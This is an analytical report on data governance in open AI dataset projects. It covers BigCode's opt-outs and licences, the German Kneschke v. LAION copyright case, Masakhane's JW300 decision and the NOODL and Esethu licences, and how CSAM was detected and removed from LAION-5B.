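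*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes The Stack v2 as periodically updated to respect opt-outs. The survey gives no dates and wrongly credits v2 with introducing the opt-out, so it is weak evidence that the updates continue.

Hughes and colleagues planned for the possibility of BigCode no longer maintaining the dataset. In that case, the project would stop distributing it in its current form and restrict the use of existing copies. The plan is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing that maintenance has lapsed and acting on it.

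### Did BigCode exclude licences that require credit?

Hughes and colleagues say that BigCode kept only code whose licence "does not have an attribution clause", meaning a condition that anyone who reuses the code must credit its author. The reason they give is that a code model can't reliably identify whose work it is reproducing. But BigCode can't have applied this rule, because the list of accepted licences in *The Stack* includes MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD, which all require people who redistribute the code to keep the author's notice.

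Kocetkov and colleagues' counts show how much difference the rule would have made. They cover all the repositories the team downloaded, including those it later removed for unsuitable licences.

| Licence | Repositories (millions) | Must the author's notice stay with the code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | 13.16 | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | 3.72 | Yes |
| BSD, 3-clause | 0.76 | Yes |
| BSD, 2-clause | 0.24 | Yes |
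| Unlicense | 0.38 | No |
| CC0 1.0 | 0.29 | No |

Four of these common permissive licences require a notice, and they cover 17.9 million repositories. The other two cover about 0.7 million. If BigCode had followed the stated rule, it would have lost most of its data. The second generation did not follow it either, since the licence list in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* includes many BSD variants and one licence called "cern-attribution-1995".

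Hughes and colleagues also contradict the claim elsewhere in the same document. They require people who download The Stack to respect attribution clauses, and they describe a search tool that lets StarCoder's users check whether its output matches code in the dataset. These measures make sense only if the dataset contains code that requires credit. The most likely explanation is a drafting error, but it affects the argument about consent. BigCode presented the rule as one of two reasons to believe that programmers would accept this use of their work. But most of those programmers had made credit a condition of using their code, and the model can't meet that condition by itself. Its users have to run the search tool and add the credit.

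### Do 44 opt-outs mean that everyone else agreed?

Millions of repositories had suitable licences, and only 44 people asked to leave. It is tempting to conclude that almost nobody minded. However, the number of requests depends on more than how many people object:

requests = owners × share who know × share of those who object × share of objectors who apply

BigCode received 44 opt-out requests, but that count alone doesn't show what share of code owners objected. Suppose a million people owned the code. If all of them knew about the opt-out and every objector applied, 0.0044% objected. If only 1,000 knew and half the objectors among them applied, 8.8% of those who knew objected. BigCode publicised the opt-out tool on social media and talked about its work at conferences and webinars, but nobody has published an estimate of how many owners heard about it.

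BigCode has some evidence that is more informative than the 44 requests because it comes from people who knew they had a choice. Between January and March 2023, its members held interviews and workshops with 50 people. Most felt neutral or positive about models learning from their permissively licensed code, everyone liked the lookup tool, and no interviewee wanted to opt out.

But these 50 people weren't typical programmers. BigCode found them through the Alan Turing Institute, its open research project The Turing Way, an Open Data Day workshop and the Mozilla Festival, all likely places to meet supporters of sharing. Most came from North America and Europe. One person who helped write the governance card also worked at the Turing Institute. Even if the 50 had been a random sample, finding no objectors among them would be statistically compatible with up to about 6% of all owners objecting,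 or 60,000 out of a million.

The objectors' reasons weaken the argument further. Some of the people who used the form said they wanted an opt-in system instead, and others who felt the same may have refused to take part in an opt-out. A programmer who knew that copies would remain might also have decided that applying was pointless. But not all 44 opposed AI training. Someone who withdrew code because it was badly written, or because it contained a password, might have been willing to contribute something else.

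So the low number of opt-outs doesn't show consent. The case for BigCode's approach is that it gave programmers more control than they usually had. Kocetkov and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained Codex on Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories without disclosing their licences or releasing the data. Programmers couldn't look themselves up in that dataset. BigCode could have tested the consent argument with fairly little effort by writing to a few thousand randomly chosen repository owners, explaining the project and asking whether they agreed.

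### LAION's links

LAION didn't filter by licence or ask permission. It publishes the web addresses of 5.85 billion images with their captions, and users must download the images from the original websites. This gives owners some control, because a photographer who takes a picture down also breaks the link. But removing a picture doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and many photographers can't take their pictures offline without losing business.

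Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found many of his pictures in LAION's data in early 2023 and asked for them to be removed. LAION refused, saying it "only maintains a database containing links to image files", according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). The technology site Basic Tutorials adds that LAION charged Kneschke a processing fee of about 900 euros.

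LAION's answer is correct about the finished dataset but leaves out how LAION made it. LAION first had to download every picture to check the captions with CLIP, and Kneschke sued over the copy it made of one of his pictures.

### Why Kneschke lost in Hamburg

German copyright law has two relevant exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns or other information. The first lets anyone, including companies, mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right to mine them. For works on the internet, this reservation must be machine-readable. The second covers research organisations with non-commercial aims, and it does not let owners opt out.

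The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024, and the Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release published by an association of picture agencies, sets out the higher court's reasoning. The judges agreed with Kneschke that LAION had reproduced the photograph without permission. But they held that checking whether a picture fits its caption is data mining, because it yields information, and that both exceptions applied.

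The first exception depended on the terms of Kneschke's picture agency. LAION had downloaded a preview image from the agency's website, where the terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". A person could easily understand this, but the judges held that Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such an objection in the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Westphal and Preiss (2025), in *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion’s scraping met copyright rules*, also give this as the reason the objection failed. The court looked at the technology of 2021, so a similar sentence might count for a more recent download, now that language models can easily understand it.

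The judges in Kneschke's case against LAION also accepted the research exception, so even a valid machine-readable objection would not have helped him. They treated building the dataset as applied research because LAION worked methodically and verifiably to produce new knowledge. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes this exception as "broad and unrestricted".

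Companies also use LAION's dataset, but the judges did not think this disqualified LAION from research status. LAION gives its results to everyone, and in their view that naturally includes businesses. This helps grassroots projects, which could hardly publish anything openly if they lost their research status because others used their work commercially. It also means that a non-profit can collect photographers' work despite their objections and then publish a dataset that helps companies find it.

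*AI and Copyright* (Grünecker, 2025) explains that the dispute concerned the download LAION made while compiling its dataset. The judges did not decide whether a company may download the same pictures and train an image generator on them. Some headlines therefore overstate the ruling, including Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, although the firm's summary correctly refers to the creation of the dataset.

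### The appeal to Germany's highest civil court

The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal, and the Federal Court of Justice heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that downloading the photograph had made a copy of it, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The remaining question is whether an exception justified the copy.

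Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software compared only one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called this a model example of data mining, because each comparison produced the information LAION wanted. Kneschke's argument seems weak, because LAION made billions of these comparisons to build one dataset. But the German rules implement an EU directive, and Koch said that the court must refer any open question about the directive to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which could delay a final judgment for a long time. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date for the German court's decision.

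A separate case may show how the Luxembourg court would approach the matter. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Maciej Szpunar advised the court on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. He considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar thinks the general data-mining exception usually covers AI training if the developer has lawful access to the works, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. If it follows this one, LAION's use of a public preview image would look fairly safe, but a collection like Books3 would not.

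The research exception matters most to grassroots projects in Germany. If the Federal Court of Justice upholds it for LAION, similar non-profits can keep compiling datasets from public web pages even when owners object. If LAION can rely only on the general exception, such projects will have to look for machine-readable objections and obey them. If neither exception applies, a project will need permission to download a picture even when it plans to publish only a link.

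## How do African language communities keep a say over their data?

The web holds too little text in African languages for a project to download it in bulk. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) counts 53 African languages among the 341 with an active Wikipedia. In FineWeb2, a web corpus of languages other than English, they make up less than 0.5% of the documents, compared with 13.3% for Russian. Much of the new data therefore has to come from speakers who write, translate or record it for the purpose.

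An opt-out like BigCode's would not help speakers of African languages much, because they generally want AI models to handle their languages. They worry that a large foreign company will turn the data into a product before local developers can, and then sell it back to them. Masakhane, a research collective for African languages, has faced the problem of permission first as a user of someone else's text and later as a publisher of its own.

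### How Masakhane works

Masakhane began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning gathering. According to *Masakhane* (2020), its founders wanted to build a community of African researchers, make datasets and tools, and learn how to run research across a continent. Their papers list the mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all") as first author to represent the whole community.

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) explains the participatory method. A translation system needs people to write texts, translate them, select texts for a dataset, build the model and judge its output. English and French have people in all these roles who can find each other, but many African languages lack some of them, or the people who build the models can't read the language. Outsiders who choose the data may not notice that sentences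 are misspelt or paired with the wrong translation.

Masakhane tried to involve speakers at every stage. It required no qualifications and assigned no fixed roles, so someone who joined hoping to translate teaching materials could learn to train a model. Members voted on the agendas of their weekly meetings and published the notes for those who couldn't attend. More than 400 people from at least 20 countries joined within about a year.

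Thirty-three members picked the languages they cared about and contributed 46 benchmarks, each a translation model with its test results. Most of the models translated from English into a total of 39 African languages. Other members made new data. A group of Nigerians translated their own religious stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member met Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

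This method let speakers influence what Masakhane built, but not what other people did with the results, because Masakhane put its data, models and code online for everyone.

### Why Masakhane gave up JW300

To learn translation, a model needs parallel text, the same sentences in two languages. Missionaries had produced much of the parallel text that existed for African languages. Hackett, of the non-profit Electronic Information for Libraries, quotes the Masakhane researcher Kathleen Siminyu, who says the Bible is so useful because translators have put it into many African languages and its chapters and verses already line up.

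Masakhane mainly used JW300, a corpus taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Agić and Vulić (2019) report in *JW300* that it covers over 300 languages, with about 100,000 sentences per language pair on average. The languages come from all over the world, so descriptions of JW300 as a corpus of 300 African languages are wrong. Hackett also calls its contents biblical texts, but Agić and Vulić's poster lists the main sources as the magazines *The Watchtower* and *Awake!* The poster gives the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". The "-ish" suggests that they were guessing at the terms, so later users should have checked them.

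Most of Masakhane's 46 benchmarks came from models trained on JW300. The corpus made quick progress possible, though it also made some models look better than they were. The Nigerian Pidgin model scored 23 out of 100 on sentences held back from JW300. Masakhane then asked a speaker to correct its translation of a COVID-19 survey, and it scored 3 against the corrected version. (The Yoruba model did far better on the survey than on JW300, so the pattern had exceptions.)

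As the work attracted interest, Masakhane asked lawyers at the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) in Nairobi whether Masakhane could use the corpus. The lawyers found that the copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website expressly ruled out text and data mining. They asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, but the Jehovah's Witnesses refused with what Siminyu called "a blatant no".

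CIPIT probably did its check before 2023, although some accounts date it to that year. Siminyu and CIPIT's acting director, Melissa Omino, described the whole affair at a conference held from 23 to 27 January 2023.

Masakhane stopped using JW300 but did not destroy the models it had already trained on it. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) reports that OPUS, a public collection of parallel text, also removed JW300.

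Masakhane might have had a good legal case in another country. Omino told Hackett that a researcher in the United States might reasonably rely on fair use, whereas Kenya has a narrower exception and Ghana has no such exception. German courts have so far let LAION rely on a research exception that copyright owners can't opt out of. Masakhane's members lived in many countries and had no single rule to rely on, so they had to be the most cautious even though they had the least text to choose from.

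The group could have avoided some of the trouble by checking copyright before it trained dozens of models. In a later talk, *The NOODL license*, Omino says the group's members thought about copyright only after they had mined the text. But they asked for advice without waiting for a complaint, and they accepted the answer.

### Individual consent and a collective say

Masakhane's members asked Omino how an American organisation could stop Africans from using text in their own languages. She answered that this is how the law works. Copyright belongs to whoever produced the text, and the people who speak the language have no share in it.

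After JW300, Masakhane and others put more effort into collecting their own data. Polity's *African languages for AI* (2025) describes one project that is recording speech in 17 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. New recordings avoid the problem with JW300, but Omino explains that the copyright belongs to whoever makes the recording, not to the speaker. Many funders require the team to publish under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that owners use to give up their rights as far as the law allows. Speakers who agreed to be recorded have no further say over the recording.

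Individual consent, in which a person agrees to the use of their own voice or words, protects people's privacy and lets them refuse. But it gives them little bargaining power, because a company that one speaker turns down can ask the next. A community can also decide collectively on what terms outsiders may use data in its language and what those outsiders owe in return. This can't replace individual consent, because a village meeting should not publish the voice of a member who objects.

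Okorie and Omino (2025) illustrate the gap with a story in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. Four African researchers use a grant to collect data in 20 languages, and everyone involved agrees to contribute. The funder applies CC0 to the data. A global company then uses it to build a translation tool, which the schools and community centres that helped can't afford.

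The story is a composite of conversations the two lawyers had between 2019 and 2024, so it can't show how often this happens. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen give better evidence for part of it in the *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026*. They write that developers have trained large language models on Masakhane's MasakhaNER dataset, and that what the models learned is available only through commercial services. Masakhane released MasakhaNER under CC BY, which allows commercial use with credit. If the companies gave credit, they complied with the licence, and the remedy would be a different licence.

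### What the NOODL licence requires

Okorie and Omino developed such a licence with colleagues in 2024. They named it the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, after an Igbo phrase for developing the community. CIPIT's *NOODL* records its launch in Dakar on 6 September 2024. A companion page, CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, goes through its five sections:

1. The definitions name a dataset provider, who grants the rights, and a data recipient, who is normally a citizen and resident of a developing country.
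2. Recipients in developing countries may use, change and share the data without paying. They may pass it on only within Africa and other developing countries.
3. Everyone must credit the contributors and put adapted versions under the same or a similar licence. Before sending data elsewhere, a recipient must check where the other party is. Users outside developing countries must pay a royalty or provide another benefit before they use the data.
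4. The provider does not guarantee that the data is accurate and accepts only limited liability.
5. A user who breaks the terms loses permission automatically but regains it by putting things right within 30 days. Permission also ends if the user's country stops counting as developing, with five years' grace.

The provider decides what the benefit should be. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, or joint work in which the people who made the dataset help build the product.

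Tarkowski (2026) explains in *An experiment in equitable data licensing* that a developing country is any that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. Users' obligations therefore depend on where they live, however rich they are. A small university in France owes something, while the largest AI companies in China owed nothing when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026. If the World Bank reclassified China, those companies would still have five years to comply. In Omino's talk, by contrast, African developers get the data on CC0 terms, Brazilians get it on Creative Commons terms, and a "multi-million dollar tech company" has to negotiate. That division would fit the licence's purpose better than the one in its text, which also requires African users to share under the same terms, a condition CC0 doesn't impose.

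Its supporters also disagree about where users in developing countries may sell products made from the data. Okorie and Omino write that these users may sell them only outside Africa and the developing world, and CIPIT's summary gives the same rule. Tarkowski found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. On the first reading, a Nairobi start-up couldn't sell a Dholuo dictation app to Kenyans, which would shut out the local businesses the licence is meant to help. A start-up would need to know which reading is correct before building on the data.

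Enforcement falls to the dataset provider, who must find out about a breach and act on it.

### How Esethu and Common Voice differ

Lelapa AI, a South African company, created the Esethu licence, which was inspired by NOODL. Some of NOODL's early reviewers, particularly at Lelapa, thought the terms should distinguish between Africa and everywhere else, because developing countries also differ in power. Esethu makes that distinction, so a Chinese or Brazilian company has to pay.

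Esethu is also more specific about the money. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes a cycle in which licence fees pay for more data in the same language. A speaker at a July 2025 workshop, reported in CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights*, said that non-African companies pay the fees and community representatives make sure they are distributed fairly. The first dataset has 10 hours of isiXhosa speech, according to ITWeb. A dataset of this size can demonstrate the process but hardly shows that fees can sustain it.

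Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech recordings, has released them under CC0, which lets anyone use the recordings for any purpose without paying or giving credit.

| | NOODL | Esethu | Common Voice under CC0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use the data without giving anything back? | Users in countries that are not high-income | Researchers and African users | Everyone |
| Who owes something? | Users in high-income countries | Companies outside Africa | Nobody |
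| What do they owe? | Whatever the provider asks for | Fees, which pay for new data | Nothing |
| Must users share adapted versions on the same terms? | Yes | Not the licence's main device | No |

CC0 is much simpler, and a volunteer who wants as many people as possible to use a recording may well prefer it. But Mozilla has doubts about using CC0 everywhere. It supported NOODL's development, and Common Voice's representative at the workshop described a tension between open access and community control. He wanted contributors to be able to change their permissions as people found new uses for the data. As with BigCode's opt-out, such changes would affect only later downloads.

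Masakhane has mostly used standard licences. Okorie and Omino list three of its projects under CC BY and a fourth under CC BY-SA, which also requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms.

### Consent in the Masakhane Playbook

Masakhane now offers a Playbook for teams that collect language data. It guides them through defining the task, obtaining consent, checking whether annotators agree with each other, and maintaining the dataset after the project ends. It includes templates for consent, licensing and governance, so a small team without a lawyer doesn't have to write its own. A companion app lets people record and label data without an internet connection.

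The Masakhane African Languages Hub, one of the Playbook's supporters, is a more formal organisation than the original collective and has programmes in health, education, farming and government services. It hopes to bring AI in more than 50 languages to a billion Africans by 2030. Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* sets out the Hub's approach, which draws on Ubuntu, the idea that people exist through their relations with others.

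The Hub wants teams to explain to people, before they consent, what they are agreeing to and how the team will use their data, in a language and format they easily understand. The team should then use the data only for the purposes they accepted. Communities should also receive fair compensation, access to the resulting technology and a clear say in how others use it.

A team can keep these promises in its own work, but an open licence makes it hard to hold others to the second. If people record their voices for a health chatbot and the team publishes the recordings under CC BY, a police force can use them to train a system for monitoring phone calls. NOODL wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since its main conditions concern where users are and what they give back. To hold outsiders to the original purpose, a team would have to control access or forbid particular uses, which its funder may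 not allow. The Hub says it tries to persuade funders to support long-term African control, but this will be difficult with those that insist on CC0.

### What 249 African language projects have documented

Most African language projects seem to fall far short of the Playbook's standards. The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria compiled a dataset on the governance of 249 of them, and several student teams analysed it in 2026.

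Gordon and Madekufamba (2026), in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, rated 57% of 249 projects as medium risk and 37% as high, which leaves about 6% as low. Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026), in a study of the same projects with the same title, rated 144 (58%) as medium risk, 60 (24%) as high and 45 (18%) as low. The results evidently depend a good deal on how each team scored risk, but both teams rated more than four-fifths of the projects as medium or high risk.

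"Risk" here mostly means missing documentation. Kolobe and Monyebodi scored projects on whether their copyright status, licence and legal basis were clear and whether anyone had analysed the intellectual property. A poor score doesn't show that a project broke the law or that its contributors objected. Gordon and Madekufamba also report that explicit licences and permissions were the strongest signs of low risk, but scoring projects as lower risk when their licences are clear will tend to produce that result.

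In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Hailu and Ngobeni sorted the projects they studied into six groups by shared features. In five of the groups, the typical project stated no licence or an ambiguous one. Universities led three of the groups, and community bodies were largely absent. If that is right, most speakers have no organisation through which to have a collective say over their data, whatever licence a project picks.

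These are short student studies, and it is unclear how well the 249 projects represent the field. The lab that compiled the data also helped create NOODL, so it has a stake in the finding that current practice is poor.

### Do restrictive terms keep people from using the data?

Putting developers off is risky when a language has very little data. If a company has to negotiate with a university in Kenya before it can use a few hours of recorded Dholuo, it may leave Dholuo out of its model. Speakers would then get neither the product nor the payment, and developers would have less material for checking whether a model is safe in Dholuo. Funders at CIPIT's workshop worried that schemes like NOODL and Esethu would be hard to scale and might become bureaucratic.

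Restrictive licences also make datasets harder to combine. Van Gassen, who audited more than twenty families of African-language corpora, points out that nobody can publish a dataset that merges CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC data, because the first licence requires the result to allow commercial use and the second forbids it. NOODL limits where people may send the data, so publishing a mixture of NOODL data and Masakhane's CC BY-SA data would probably break one of the licences. Okorie and Omino accept that more licences mean more confusion, and call for guidance and tools that check compatibility.

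NOODL's supporters reply that the inconvenience is partly the point. A company that has to contact the people who made a dataset can't treat them as an anonymous source of raw material. Tarkowski adds that open terms favour whoever can move fastest, so foreign products may take the market before local developers have found the money to compete. (The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's analysis, so it isn't entirely independent of the licence's backers.)

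NaijaVoices, which has over 1,800 hours of speech in Nigerian languages, is the best evidence that commercial restrictions needn't keep a dataset small. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* explains that researchers can use it free, while commercial users make agreements that support the communities. This puts the burden on the users most able to bear it. NOODL's geographical test is cruder because it also burdens university researchers in rich countries, who are unlikely to take business from anyone.

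### Who speaks for a language?

Dholuo's roughly five million speakers have never voted on who may use their language. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, show that "community" can mean people with traditional knowledge, linguists, AI developers or people who post on social media. These groups have conflicting interests. South Africa's public broadcaster told researchers who asked for language data that they would need a licence first because the data might have commercial value.

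NOODL gives the rights to the dataset provider, and Tarkowski notes that it has no process for a community to decide what benefit to ask for. A university could therefore choose the benefit and keep it. The definition of a recipient is also a problem, because a Dholuo speaker living in London is not a resident of a developing country. CIPIT's wording leaves some room for people it doesn't explicitly cover, and Okorie and Omino write of users "in or from" Africa. But a community licence should be clearer about members who have moved abroad.

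The first group to use the NOODL licence was at Maseno University in Kenya, where the people who helped create a Dholuo speech dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose this licence. This approach is workable because they can speak for those who did the work, a group small enough to consult, without claiming to represent all five million speakers. NOODL's creators also provide a "split sheet", on which contributors record at the start what each person did and what percentage is theirs. A project that claimed to speak only for its contributors would have a much stronger case than one that claimed to speak for everyone who uses the language.

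### Can anyone enforce the licence?

Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone sue them. Tracing is especially hard when someone trains a language model on the data, because a few hours of text or speech have little visible effect on a model trained on vastly more. As of April 2026, Tarkowski knew of only one dataset under NOODL, and nobody had yet shown that the license's benefit-sharing duty could be enforced.

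The JW300 case shows that a notice can work without a lawsuit, but only because Masakhane looked for it and obeyed it. NOODL's creators hope education and outreach will encourage others to do the same. This may work with universities and with companies that want a good relationship with African developers, but it is less likely to work with a company that collects everything it can find and doesn't publish its sources.

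It helps if a provider keeps the files behind a request form, because it then at least knows who has them. Someone has to run the form, check where applicants live and follow up on what they promised, and Tarkowski concludes that the licence needs a trusted institution to do this for the community. To deal with users who never apply, Okorie and Omino want governments to set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets.

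## How do they find and remove illegal or private material?

A web crawl picks up whatever people have left online, including photographs of sexually abused children and passwords in computer code. Grassroots projects can't check billions of files by hand. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they can't legally try, since viewing or even searching for such images is a federal crime in the United States, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). So software has to do most of the work, and LAION and BigCode have both published enough to show how well theirs did. (Some projects also filter out dangerous knowledge, but they do that to limit what the finished model can do.)

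### What LAION filtered out before release

LAION first built its filters for LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from August 2021. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, describes the steps:

1. CLIP, the model that LAION also used to check captions, compared each picture with a list of words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn".
2. If either of the two closest words was sexual, the software tagged the picture as unsafe or unsure.
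3. The software dropped tagged pictures whose captions mentioned children or teenagers.
4. It also dropped tagged pictures that CLIP placed close to words for young people.

The last two steps seem to have covered only tagged pictures. If so, an abuse image that CLIP didn't tag as sexual stayed in the dataset regardless of its caption.

LAION's own check suggested that this would happen. Its volunteers looked at 3,456 entries by hand and found 12 sexual images. The software had missed 8 of them and wrongly flagged 73 harmless pictures. Schuhmann accepted that the tagging could improve but didn't think it was an issue, because sexual images made up less than 1% of the data. Twelve images are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but in a dataset with billions of entries, even a small percentage is a large number of images, and some of the missed ones may be illegal.

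For LAION-5B, the team trained a classifier to score how likely an image is to be sexual. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that it flagged 3% of the images. LAION tried to remove illegal images but kept other sexual images, with their scores, so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to leave out. It strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

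Schuhmann and colleagues also encouraged people to explore the data and report whatever the filters had missed. Open projects usually find mistakes this way, and it can work for offensive pictures, but it works badly for CSAM because an honest volunteer who goes looking for it may be breaking the law.

There were warnings, though. In 2021, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote on the group's public chat server that LAION had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, someone told Hugging Face about an entry whose caption suggested paedophilia. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and the team had removed it anyway. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote at one point that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none.

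### How hash matching works

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began a systematic search in September 2023, after an AI researcher outside Stanford reported a suspicious entry. Thiel relied mainly on hash lists.

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but nobody can turn the hash back into the file. Child protection organisations with legal permission to view abuse images make a list of the hashes of images they have confirmed. A dataset project can calculate the hashes of its own files and delete any whose hashes are on the list. Nobody at the project has to see the images, because an analyst has already looked at each one.

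A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if anyone alters the file at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, of which Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known example, describes how an image looks and can still match after someone resizes it. Neither kind of hash finds an image that nobody has reported yet.

Thiel started with the links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be sexual. PhotoDNA fetched and checked the pictures, so Stanford never downloaded them, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) verified the matches. Thiel then searched for entries similar to the confirmed ones, and used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to suggest images that weren't on any list.

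Thiel told Hendrix, in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), that PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second by default. Checking all 5.85 billion links at that rate would take 37 years. The team examined about 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, reported that the search had found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. The true number was almost certainly higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead and some pictures used for training could no longer be examined. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total might be two to five times what the team had found.

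### Who should have told whom?

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) declared "zero tolerance" for illegal content. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it also said that EU law required the immediate deletion of such data.

LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the finding from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. People who find a security flaw normally tell the software's maintainers first and give them time to fix it. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he hadn't contacted LAION, but said the report wasn't "some kind of gotcha". He had passed the links to C3P and its American counterpart, which could get the pictures taken offline.

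Thiel criticises LAION for not consulting a child-safety organisation before release. He told Hendrix that with such help, LAION could have removed every known abuse image while collecting the data. That is probably an overstatement, since no organisation's list is complete. But the judges in LAION's copyright case noted that it had to download each picture to check its caption, so it could have calculated a hash then. Thiel also thought some of LAION's filter words were badly chosen. "Underage", for example, is a legal term that an image model is unlikely to interpret correctly, and people who share abuse images don't use it in captions.

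Both complaints seem fair, but the second matters more. An earlier warning would probably have stopped the downloads some weeks sooner, since LAION took the dataset down within a day of hearing the news. Consulting experts at the start could have kept most of the known images out of a dataset that was public for more than a year.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also let the problem through. It gave LAION-5B a best paper award, as Gupta (2024) points out in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*. The conference's ethics reviewers had raised severe concerns about harmful material but still recommended acceptance, partly because LAION would share the dataset anyway. This suggests that rejection wouldn't have stopped the release, but the conference could at least have made the award depend on a check against hash lists.

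### What did LAION remove in 2024?

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION happened to have the hashes it needed because it had calculated one for every image in early 2023, to protect users against someone swapping the picture behind a link. It could therefore compare its hashes with its partners' lists without opening any suspicious links.

| Who supplied the hashes? | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
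| --- | --- | --- |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (United Kingdom) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel, at Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each match once | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, although LAION's announcement gives their sum as 2,236. The counts overlap because more than one partner had identified some of the images.

The table also shows that the choice of partner greatly affects how many matches a project finds. When LAION withdrew the dataset, it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, whose list would have found 18 of the 2,236 matches. Even C3P's much longer list found only about half. At least 1,089 of the matches came only from Thiel's hashes, so someone had to search this particular dataset to find them.

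LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of links. The number is an upper bound on working links to files that LAION's partners had listed, since many of the links were probably dead by then. The number of abuse images could be higher, because MD5 matching would miss resized copies of known images and any image that nobody had reported. At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes also matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION doesn't explain why.

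### Why not just use a stricter classifier?

A classifier can recognise images that aren't on any list. But abuse images are so rare in LAION-5B that even an accurate classifier would mostly discard harmless pictures:

5.85 billion links ÷ 2,236 matches ≈ 2.6 million links per match

1% of 5.85 billion links ≈ 58 million links

A classifier that caught all 2,236 illegal pictures and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would remove about 26,000 harmless pictures for each illegal one. People couldn't check the flagged pictures afterwards, because there would be too many and looking at them may be illegal.

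LAION accepted losses on this scale. After removing the matches, it produced two versions, both of which also drop pictures according to the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1. For the "research" version, it removed pictures that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their captions, using keywords that child protection organisations had recommended. That came to 65 million links, or 1.1%. For "research-safe", it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to get rid of most sexual images, and removed 176 million links, or 3%. (Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, so more must have gone than these figures account for.)

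A dataset of this size can spare 65 million pictures, and deleting that many hid the illegal links among the other deletions. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of abuse images. That risk had made Thiel doubt whether anyone could safely clean LAION-5B. Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted links matched abuse material. Thiel had concluded by December 2023 that hosts should stop offering the dataset, which would have been safer still, but researchers would have lost one of the largest image collections that outsiders can inspect.

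Both versions are gated on Hugging Face. Users must give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, and LAION strongly advises against building products with it.

### Photographs of children that aren't illegal

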